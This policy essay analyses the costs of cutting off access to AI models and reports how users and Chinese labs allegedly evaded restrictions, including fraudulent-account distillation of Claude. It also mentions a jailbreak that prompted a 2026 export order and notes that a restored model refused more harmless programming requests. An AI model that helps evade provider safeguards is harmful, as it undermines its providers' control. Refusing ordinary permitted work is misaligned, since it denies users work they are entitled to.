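Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips rented them abroad, until the November rule restricted that too. Some got around the restrictions on American models in similar ways. Nobody knows how many, because people who break a provider's terms have reason to hide it. But researchers have looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific papers, and Anthropic has published figures on accounts it says Chinese AI developers used under false pretences.

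### ChatGPT in papers from excluded countries

In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) estimated how often scientists used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They ran the classifier on preprints, which scientists post online before peer review. They counted a preprint as coming from an excluded country only if none of its authors had legal access.

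By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China, compared with 11 percent from countries where ChatGPT was available. It flagged 2 to 4.5 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, which were probably false alarms. That error rate was similar in both groups of countries, so it can't explain the gap.

Until early February 2023, while ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot of its kind, scientists in excluded countries used it about as much as those elsewhere. Over the whole period, use was higher in excluded countries, by 7.9 percentage points in biomedical preprints and 2.2 points in a sample from physics, computer science and related fields. Some of the later use may have involved other models, but Chinese use was already high before Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023.

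ChatGPT use was probably higher in restricted countries because scientists there often gain more from automatic polishing, as a Chinese biologist who has to publish in English does compared with a British one. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was restricted. Their conclusion that the restrictions were ineffective in science goes a little too far, because Chinese scientists may have wanted the tool more than Japanese or Korean ones did, and might have used it even more without the restrictions. But the study is good evidence that the exclusion was far from complete.

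This evidence also covers an easy case of getting around a cutoff. Polishing an abstract takes only a few requests, and the text isn't secret, since its author is about to publish it. All the data predate OpenAI's block of July 2024 and Anthropic's identity checks of 2026.

### The distillation figures

Chinese AI developers have allegedly used American models on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September it said it had disrupted similar efforts by seven Chinese laboratories over the previous eight months, according to *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (The Business Times, 2026).

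| Anthropic's report | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts Anthropic called fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three developers |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Included above |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | Included above |
| September 2026, on May to July | Moonshot | More than 23 million | 5,380 |
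| September 2026, on May to July | Alibaba | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives the breakdown for February. It also reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is right, MiniMax had access to the model almost as soon as Anthropic's paying customers did.

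Moonshot's customers also used Claude, apparently without knowing it. Anthropic says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's own. Most of the accounts involved appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

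All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI has made similar accusations but has not confirmed Anthropic's numbers. Just Security reports that in February OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI has also linked part of the extraction campaign it announced in September to people associated with Moonshot.

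The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in September. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot told Chinese media that architectural changes had improved its Kimi K3 model, and denied that the gains came from distillation. That denial covers only the source of K3's gains, so it could be true even if Moonshot used Claude through false accounts.

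### Why these routes would serve a government badly

A scientist who uses a model to polish a few abstracts a year is hard to notice. Alibaba's alleged traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account if it was using about 3,500 accounts at the time. Anthropic says it recognises distillation partly by high volume and by repetitive prompts aimed at particular abilities. A government department that gave a model to thousands of officials would also generate enough traffic to be noticed. It could avoid attention by limiting use, but most of its staff would then have no access.

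Interruptions also matter less to an AI developer collecting training data than to a government body such as a tax office, which needs the model to keep answering new questions. The developer keeps every answer it has received, even after the provider closes its accounts. Losing access still hurts developers, though. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Voice of America that efforts against distillation would soon affect some Chinese laboratories, because they use other models' outputs to refine their own between major releases.

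Confidentiality may be the most serious obstacle for a government. According to Anthropic, someone probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army asked Moonshot's Kimi whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Moonshot had been forwarding its users' requests, so the question reached Anthropic, which described it in a public report. The Free Press Journal reports that traffic relayed through DeepSeek exposed working login details for a Russian government database, and that other relayed material came from a Chinese police case-management system. A ministry that knowingly used a middleman could decide what to send, but both the middleman and the provider could still read it.

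Getting around a cutoff can also carry legal risk. The engineers at Ant and ByteDance who used Claude against Anthropic's terms reportedly broke no law, so their employers risked little more than losing the accounts. A government that did the same would be breaking an agreement in its own name and could lose its lawful services from the same provider. If an export order were in force, intermediaries with business in the United States might face penalties for helping, and many would probably refuse.

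All of these routes also depend on the provider still serving someone else. Italians could get round the 2023 ban with a VPN because ChatGPT was still running in France. When Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone in June 2026, the order was almost impossible to evade because no one had a working account to lend. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used the model. Fable 5 was named in 82 percent of the code changes they proposed while it was available, and in less than 1 percent during the suspension.

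### What Italian programmers lost in 2023

Economists have studied Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, because programmers there suddenly lost the tool while their neighbours kept it. The studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every change. They compare the change in activity in Italy with the change in other European countries, a method called difference-in-differences. If activity in Italy would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the other countries, any gap that opens after the ban is the ban's effect.

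In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban before recovering. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that other people can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of those users published a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

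A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a larger sample and a quite different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. The share of Italian users who closed an issue (resolved a reported bug or request) fell by about a third, from a low base. Less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of it.

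One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it gave incorrect answers to 52 percent of 517 programming questions, and beginners may have lost time on mistakes they couldn't spot. They also say ChatGPT may have been a distraction. GitHub Copilot, a tool made for writing code, kept working throughout the ban. Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose sharply in Italy, so some programmers probably still had access to ChatGPT.

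Losses did appear over a longer period. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. During the ban, Italians' code output fell by 6.4 percent, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 percent. Once ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6 percent more than before the ban.

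Beginners seemed to gain from losing ChatGPT in one study and to depend on it most in the other. Bonabi and colleagues think four days are too few to judge software work, which goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. Their longer study period gives a better estimate of how a month without the tool affected programmers, although it leaves more time for something else to have changed in Italy. Both studies average over all active programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so the loss to those who relied on it was probably larger than 6.4 percent.

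These results are for the models of early 2023, which people used mainly for answers and pieces of code. By 2026 programmers were having models write whole changes, so losing all such models at once might well disrupt work more. The June order isn't evidence either way, because it removed only the newest models.

### What Fable 5's users lost in 2026

Hua compared the 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model, but never Fable 5. The study identified which model helped with a change from a label that Claude Code can add. Its main measure was the share of proposed changes accepted into a project within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may well be zero.

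Most of these developers switched to Opus 4.8, and about three-quarters of their changes during the suspension carried an Opus 4.8 label. It scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming ability, but the developers did not slow down. Their daily rate of proposed changes was 4.8 before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

This result has several limits. More than 90 percent of changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95 percent were accepted by the person who proposed them, so acceptance is a poor measure of quality. Developers might also have spent longer correcting Opus 4.8's work, which the data would not capture. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had had time to build a product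 or a working routine around it.

When Fable 5 came back, only 27 percent of the group's changes over the following two weeks named it. Some developers may have decided that Opus 4.8 was good enough. But the restored Fable 5 also blocked more harmless programming requests than the version the order had removed, so the low figure isn't a reliable measure of what developers thought of that earlier version.

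The gap was smaller still for office work. On *BusinessCaseBench*, a test of tasks from across the business disciplines, Fable 5 scored 88.0 percent and Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4 percent, a difference too small to mean anything. The benchmark's paper, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), suggests that Fable 5's strengths may lie more in software engineering and cybersecurity.

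These results fit a prediction made a week into the suspension. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that Europe's short-run loss would be modest because other models could do most of the same work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the commentary considered comparable to Fable 5, was still on sale, and models with published weights were only months behind. Unlike cloud services, American AI models were also not yet deeply embedded in Europe's public administration or critical infrastructure. According to the commentary, the damage would grow only if the restriction lasted and American models pulled well ahead of the alternatives.

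It also correctly predicted that the US government would restore access, partly because the order shut out foreign staff whom American laboratories needed to develop their models. A customer deciding on 13 June whether to rebuild its software couldn't have counted on access being restored.

Little of the disruption to particular businesses is documented. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, write that customers in allied countries, including governments, were cut off without notice and had no claim under their contracts, but this does not show how much they lost. The National Law Review expected trouble at companies whose software adopts the latest model automatically, because they could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. It thought others might reach the model through an alias or a supplier's product and find out only when something stopped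 working.

### The exception for cyber defence

The AI Frontiers commentary itself made an exception for some work in cyber defence, where a weaker model may miss flaws that a stronger one would find. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* makes the objection more strongly, arguing that tools like Mythos help defenders only if access is "reliable and uninterrupted". An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so losing access for two weeks could matter more to a bank's security team than to its marketing department. The fund reports that leading voices in the field called the decision an own goal that had alienated allies and weakened shared defences.

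Tests of a later model suggest how much worse a substitute could be for this work. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies tried Kimi K3, then the most capable model planned for release with published weights, on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times. On a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser, it never took full control, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. Conditions for Glasswing partners with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, would have been closer to those of the tests.

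The objection is therefore much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Anthropic argued in its defence that other models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. If so, defenders could have used those models to find the same flaws. The German Marshall Fund also says the average time to repair flaws fell by roughly 47 percent in 2025 as AI scanning spread. Mythos did not exist yet, so weaker models must have made much of that improvement possible.

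The fund also does not name an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski, who regard access to the best models as part of national cyber defence, call the danger "prospective rather than immediate", since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and unpatched software. They expect the danger to grow as models improve. Defenders outside the United States were still without Mythos 5 after the order ended, because Anthropic restored it to American organisations first.

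### What made a cutoff cheap or dear

| Cutoff | What users could turn to | Warning | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | GitHub Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN | A day at most | Four weeks | No overall effect in the first four working days; 6.4 percent less code over the month |
| OpenAI's API in China, 2024 | Azure OpenAI and Chinese models | 15 days | Still in force | Not measured |
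| Claude in ByteDance's Trae, 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Chinese models | None in the rule, two months in practice | No known return | Trae kept running without Claude |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | None for customers | 19 days, one more than the order itself | No detectable effect on developers' output |
| Mythos 5 outside the United States, June 2026 | Models less able to find software flaws | None for customers | More than 19 days | Not measured |

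Access to substitutes seems to have mattered more than advance notice. Fable 5's users had no notice but carried on almost as before, because another strong model was available through the same company and the same tools. OpenAI's fifteen days' notice in 2024 was useful mainly because Chinese developers had alternatives, including Chinese companies competing for their business.

Rented chips are harder to replace than a model. Chinese developers that lose rented Nvidia chips under the November rule may have to train on Huawei's instead, which require different supporting software and which China still struggles to produce in quantity. Lin reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model was already behind schedule in November 2026 and that, according to one of Reuters' sources, the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases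 could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. These forecasts come from unnamed people, but the predicted delays are much larger than any effect that researchers have found from losing a single model.

The effect of deep integration is harder to judge because none of the measured cases involved much of it. ChatGPT had been available for four months when Italy lost access, and Fable 5 for three days when it was cut off, so both studies looked at people who could still remember how they had worked before. An organisation that had spent years fitting its records, staff and procedures to one model would probably lose more, even with a good replacement available, because it would have to test and adjust everything connected to the old one.

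Longer cutoffs caused different kinds of loss as well as larger ones. In the first days of the ban, Italian programmers seem mainly to have put off small repairs or looked for a way around it. Over four weeks they also took up fewer new programming languages, which could go on affecting their work after ChatGPT returned. Nineteen days without Fable 5 was too short to reveal much loss of that kind, particularly since the developers who lost it still had a capable model to learn from.

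## Can promises or shared dependence make access harder to revoke?

Most of Fable 5's users lost little in June 2026 because they had a good substitute. A government using an American model that was harder to replace would want some assurance that it could keep its access. At least two governments asked Washington for such an assurance within two weeks of the order.

### Assurances from Washington

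On 25 June S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, said US officials had told his delegation that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". According to *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026), India had raised the matter at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that aims to build AI supply chains without China.

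Krishnan called this "an understanding" and "an assurance", both of which are less binding than a treaty. On the day he spoke, Indian customers had been without Fable 5 for almost two weeks. The words "once it is provided" also limit the promise to access India already has. Krishnan added that the Americans were looking at ways to review models before release, and a review would let them withhold a new model from India without breaking the promise. By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for such reviews. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

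If US officials had given India the same assurance on 1 June, the Commerce Department would have had to keep it, even though the State Department runs Pax Silica and Commerce issued the June order without a formal review by other agencies. Exempting Indians would have raised the same practical problem as exempting the British, because Anthropic couldn't apply the ban by nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have kept the promise only by narrowing the order or not issuing it, and it seems unlikely that a spoken assurance would have led him to do either.

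India could not have sued over a remark at a summit, so the consequence of breaking the promise would have been lost trust. A commentary on the national security site War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. That harm is real, but it builds up slowly and falls mainly on American companies, while the official who signs an order has to deal with an immediate danger.

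In November India, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but they commit only to protecting technology and infrastructure from hostile actors and to setting up working groups. None of them promises to keep supplying the others. The declaration was an obvious place for the United States to put its June assurance in writing if it had meant the assurance to be binding.

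The European Union asked for guaranteed access to advanced chips and AI models and didn't get it. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington in late June to sign the Pax Silica declaration, which the European Commission announced on 25 June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) says the guarantee was Viola's main request and that he went home without even an informal promise. He had warned that limits on frontier models could harden Europe's attitude to American technology, according to *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026). It is odd that India got an assurance from the same round of meetings and the EU did not. Krishnan may have made more of a friendly remark than the Americans intended.

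Reiners thinks the United States should give Europe a guarantee anyway. He thinks the June order was a hasty response to a jailbreak, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off its own companies' sales. Washington would therefore give up little by offering a guarantee, and it would help keep Europe away from Chinese models. But if he is right about June, a promise never to use access for coercion would not have prevented the cutoff. Europe would need a promise that also covered withdrawals for safety reasons, the kind a government is least likely to give.

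Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, tries to deal with safety withdrawals directly. Pablo Chavez, who has held policy posts at Google and Microsoft, proposes rules for cutting off allies and trusted partners:

- The government could act only on listed grounds, such as evading sanctions, stealing weights or a serious security breach.
- It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and say which legal power it was using. A faster procedure would exist for narrowly defined emergencies.
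- If the concern was a model's abilities and not a particular customer, it would have to justify the breadth of the restriction and choose the narrowest one that worked.
- AI that a partner relied on for health care and other essential services would keep running even during an emergency.

The notice rule might not have helped in June 2026, because Lutnick would presumably have called the jailbreak an emergency. The breadth rule would have been harder for him to satisfy, because he banned every foreigner from using Fable 5 for any purpose. So Chavez's rules might have produced a smaller cutoff.

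Chavez would begin by writing these limits into deals under the American AI Exports Program, through which the US government promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes these as "full-stack" packages provided by US-led suppliers. Chavez later wants Congress to pass the limits into law. He points out that the powers to cut off access sit in permanent statutes, while the next president could revoke a restraint that exists only in a programme or an executive order. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. A statute would be harder to undo, though Congress could still repeal it.

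### Promises with conditions attached

A promise of access can give whoever makes it new leverage over the state that receives it. According to Daily Sabah, the State Department has said it won't consider a country a trusted partner in Pax Silica if it is "substantively engaging" in efforts that promote a rival vision of AI. The most likely target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both groups within about three weeks. Singapore, which signed the San Francisco Declaration, was also considering WAICO.

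Suppose Singapore's hospitals ran on an American model, Washington had promised to keep serving trusted partners, and WAICO then invited Singapore to help draft a technical standard. The State Department would decide whether helping counted as "substantively engaging", and it wouldn't have to decide in advance. It could hint that the hospitals' access was in doubt, or withdraw it and maintain that Singapore had broken the terms. Because the promise would protect Singapore's access only as long as its foreign policy suited Washington, Singapore might well decline the invitation before anyone threatened it, and it would decline more invitations as its hospitals came to rely more on the model.

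Pax Silica doesn't promise access yet, so a member that also joined WAICO would risk only its standing in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but most of the 24 signatories counted in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* didn't either, so Kazakhstan's absence proves little.

Conditions are less dangerous when they concern the thing supplied and the recipient can check for itself whether it has met them. The United States has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates keeps to agreed security terms, with audits and joint oversight. Chavez reports that officials called the promise "ironclad", and he thinks breaking such a public promise would hurt the US government more than breaking a quieter one. But the promise covers chips, and Lutnick's June order barred Emiratis from Fable 5 along with everybody else.

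### What a company can promise

In April 2025 Microsoft announced that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". It said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A year later, Microsoft's *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) said that it had done so.

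Microsoft can keep this promise in full and still stop the service, because it has promised only to challenge an order in court. A European government could claim breach of contract if Microsoft failed to sue, but if Microsoft sued and lost, it would have kept its promise. It would also have to obey the order during the case unless a judge suspended it.

No American company can promise to disobey a government order to cut off a country. A contract can make a company pay for ending a service, but courts generally won't enforce an agreement to commit a crime, and Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal as well as civil penalties. Even without those penalties, a company with its head office, executives and most of its computers in the United States has too much within the government's reach to defy it. Selling through a European subsidiary doesn't change this if the American parent controls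 the weights. A board of European nationals now oversees Microsoft's European data centres, but it cannot release a model that the parent is forbidden to supply.

Microsoft's pledge would almost certainly not have helped in June 2026, because Lutnick ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models rather than ordering Microsoft to suspend its European cloud. The pledge also covers only Microsoft's contracts with national governments and the European Commission, so a bank or hospital would need its own promise.

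The International Criminal Court, which is based in the Netherlands but is not part of any national government, had a similar problem in 2025. After the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose email service for the whole court.

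Like a promise to disobey, a notice period fails against a government order because the provider must comply with the order. Anthropic's standard notice period is 30 days, but the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to comply, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also reports. Anthropic would have had to skip the notice even if its contract hadn't allowed that. A longer notice period could still protect customers when the provider itself decides to cut them off. Chinese-owned firms in Singapore lost access to Claude in September 2025 because of Anthropic's own decision, and a contract that guaranteed them a year's notice could have held.

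### Local servers and copies in reserve

A company has to obey a cutoff order, so some customers look for arrangements that would limit the order's effect. American cloud companies sell several as "sovereign cloud". Amazon's European version is run by EU residents, and Google offers one that customers can disconnect from outside networks entirely.

Moving the servers does little by itself to make access harder to revoke. If Anthropic ran Fable 5 in Frankfurt, its staff could switch it off there as easily as in Virginia, and the June order applied worldwide. The security of access depends on who can stop the model from answering and who supplies its updates.

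| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Who supplies updates | Likely effect of an order like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers on the user's soil | The provider | The provider | Service stops at once |
| Local partner runs the provider's software | The partner, and also the provider if the software needs its permission to run | The provider | Service may continue for a time, at some legal risk to the partner |
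| Copy on the user's own disconnected computers | The user | The provider, by separate delivery | The current version keeps running but gets no updates |
| Weights in escrow | Whoever controls their release | Nobody, unless the provider keeps depositing new versions | Service starts again only if the holder releases the weights and the user has computers ready |

Sovereign clouds often advertise "customer-held keys", but these are usually keys to the customer's data. They prevent the provider from reading a ministry's files, but don't ensure that the ministry can keep running a model. A separate key may protect the model's weights. If the provider holds that key and the machines must fetch it at every restart, the provider can withhold it, and the ministry's copy will stop working the next time the machines restart, such as after a power cut.

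In Germany, the company Delos Cloud runs Microsoft's software for public bodies, using local staff and data centres. Microsoft has also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court forces it to suspend services. Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*, quotes Smith as saying that these continuity arrangements would follow if Microsoft found itself losing. The arrangements are meant for the end of a lawsuit, and in June 2026 the service would have stopped long before that. Microsoft also promised copies only of its code and did not mention model weights, and it would presumably need other companies' agreement to include their models.

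A fully disconnected copy gives much better protection. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say that customers can already run AI models this way on hardware they own. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once the technology has spread beyond its reach. A ministry with its own working copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it on 13 June, whether or not that was lawful. But there is no sign that Anthropic offered such copies, and a provider has good reason not to, because it could no longer watch for misuse and the weights could be stolen from one more place.

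Escrow is a compromise between hosting a model and giving the customer a copy. The provider deposits the weights with a third party, who releases them to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as an unjustified cutoff. To make the deposit harder to steal or block, the provider could encrypt it and split the key among, say, five countries so that any three could rebuild the key. No single country could then release the weights or prevent their release.

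An escrow gives no protection against the provider's government if that government can veto the release of the weights. Without a veto, the government would give up control of the model on the day of the deposit, before any dispute, so a government worried about the model's abilities would probably forbid the deposit. The weights in escrow would also have to be recent. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick acted, so a reserve updated quarterly would have held an older model. No frontier provider appears to have offered a foreign government such an escrow.

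The EU has focused on who owns and runs its suppliers. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, public bodies would have to use higher-assurance services for more sensitive work. The lowest of four levels requires infrastructure in the EU, and the highest requires a supply chain free from foreign interference. GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes the aim as ensuring that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. Chavez objects that a European company may still depend on American chips, models and updates, and in June a European-owned service built on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model like any other customer. The objection is weaker against the highest level, but few suppliers could meet that level soon.

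The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. The EU, which was already building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, continued anyway. A provider of hosted AI can't make a similar commitment, because it needs to be able to refuse customers who don't pay or who attack its service.

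### What the United States needs from others

Allies might also protect their access by making a cutoff harmful to the United States. The AI Frontiers commentary on the June order argues that Europe and other mid-sized powers have more bargaining power than they use. The supply chain for chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and American AI companies want more computing power, foreign revenue and foreign engineers. According to the commentary, the United States is unlikely to be able to keep restricting its models while relying on its allies for so much.

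Chip-making equipment looks like the strongest of these levers, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If ASML stopped deliveries, the machines already in chip factories would keep running, so the shortage would take months to appear. Stopping maintenance would work faster. Either step would also harm ASML and factories in friendly countries, and the United States partly controls this lever. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) recounts how Washington pressed the Netherlands, over ASML's objections, to stop selling top-end machines to China. Brookings notes that US export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology.

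The EU seems to have protected this leverage without using it to win access. Reiners reports that France dropped its opposition to joining Pax Silica after informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's equipment. The Europeans kept that much control of their own exports but got no promise about American models.

Data centres would take longer to become a source of influence. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic's agreement to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month as evidence of how scarce computing power is. If Anthropic relied on data centres in Spain or Norway, cutting off Europe would put its operations at risk. But European data centres mostly run on American-designed chips, which the US government can withhold. A host country that disconnected a data centre would probably also cut off some of its own hospitals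 and businesses.

Foreign revenue gives the provider a reason to lobby, but the provider doesn't make the final decision. Anthropic lost all its Fable 5 sales during the suspension, including American ones, and the government relented only after the company had improved its safeguards and made new commitments. The president's attitude may also have mattered. The Next Web reports that a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit seemed to soften Trump's view of the company.

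Foreign staff probably had more effect, since the order barred some of the people developing the models from using them. Lutnick's first exceptions, on 26 June, restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees but did nothing for their home countries. France, for example, can't easily use its engineers in San Francisco as leverage, because it can't order them home.

China has gone furthest in using a counter-threat. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. It has suspended other controls, on rare earths and battery materials, until January 2027, and could bring them back. The United States relaxed some of its chip controls in 2025, but Reiners attributes this to fear of losing the Chinese market to Huawei, so it is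 unclear how much China's export controls contributed. American AI companies still refuse to serve customers in China directly. An ally would find such threats harder to make, because it may rely on the United States for its defence and would risk far more than access to a model.

None of this deterred the order of 12 June. A counter-threat works only if the decision-maker considers it beforehand, and the Commerce Department was reacting quickly to a jailbreak. It probably wasn't aiming at allies. Shared dependence might do more against a slow, deliberate cutoff, because officials would discuss it for weeks and foreign suppliers would have time to respond.

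Meyers (2026) argues in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength* that Europe should concentrate on technologies the rest of the world can't do without, rather than steer European demand to local suppliers. Other countries' dependence on Europe could make a deliberate cutoff less likely, but a hospital that relied on a foreign model would still need a substitute ready in case one happened.

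### American uranium for Tarapur

Countries with nuclear power stations have faced a similar problem for much longer. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and India agreed to use only American fuel in them. At the time, hardly any other supplier outside the communist countries could have sold India enriched uranium.

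In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur, but the test turned American opinion against nuclear exports to India. Shipments to Tarapur continued for some years, with delays. In 1978 Congress passed a law barring such exports, after a grace period, to countries that would not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India refused. In 1980 the American nuclear regulator rejected two shipments, President Jimmy Carter overruled it, and the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. Two years later the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

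India had a formal, fixed-term agreement, which is much more than Krishnan described in 2026, but a later American law overrode it. Breaking the agreement put American control over the used fuel, which contains plutonium, in dispute. India argued that the United States had not kept its side of the agreement and so could no longer stop India from reprocessing the fuel, but this did not bring American shipments back. Tarapur kept running because fuel already in a reactor lasts a year or more, which gave the diplomats time, and because a second supplier had appeared.

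Fears of similar disputes helped bring about a fuel bank run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Since 2019 the agency has owned a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. A member state can buy from it if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government. All of the state's peaceful nuclear activities must be under IAEA inspection, and the agency must have no unresolved concerns about them. The head of the agency applies these criteria, so the former supplier has no veto.

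The guarantee is narrow. The country has to pay for the uranium, and a manufacturer must still turn it into fuel rods. The bank couldn't support several large reactors for long. It also wouldn't have helped Tarapur, because India has never accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities. A country is most likely to lose its supplier during a dispute over inspections, and a country in such a dispute tends to fail the bank's inspection requirements.

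A hosted AI service has no exact equivalent of this reserve. A ministry can't store next year's answers the way a power station can store next year's uranium, because it doesn't yet know what it will need to ask. Its requests will fail as soon as the provider switches the model off.

The closest thing to a stockpile is a copy of the weights, with enough computers to run it. Unlike uranium, weights never run out, but they go out of date as newer models appear. The IAEA can sell one reactor's worth of uranium and know how much the buyer has, but a state that has the weights in usable form can copy them and run them indefinitely. A supplier willing to sell a reserve of fuel might therefore refuse to deposit weights. States that want a stockpile currently have to use models whose weights are already public, and most of the strongest of these are Chinese.

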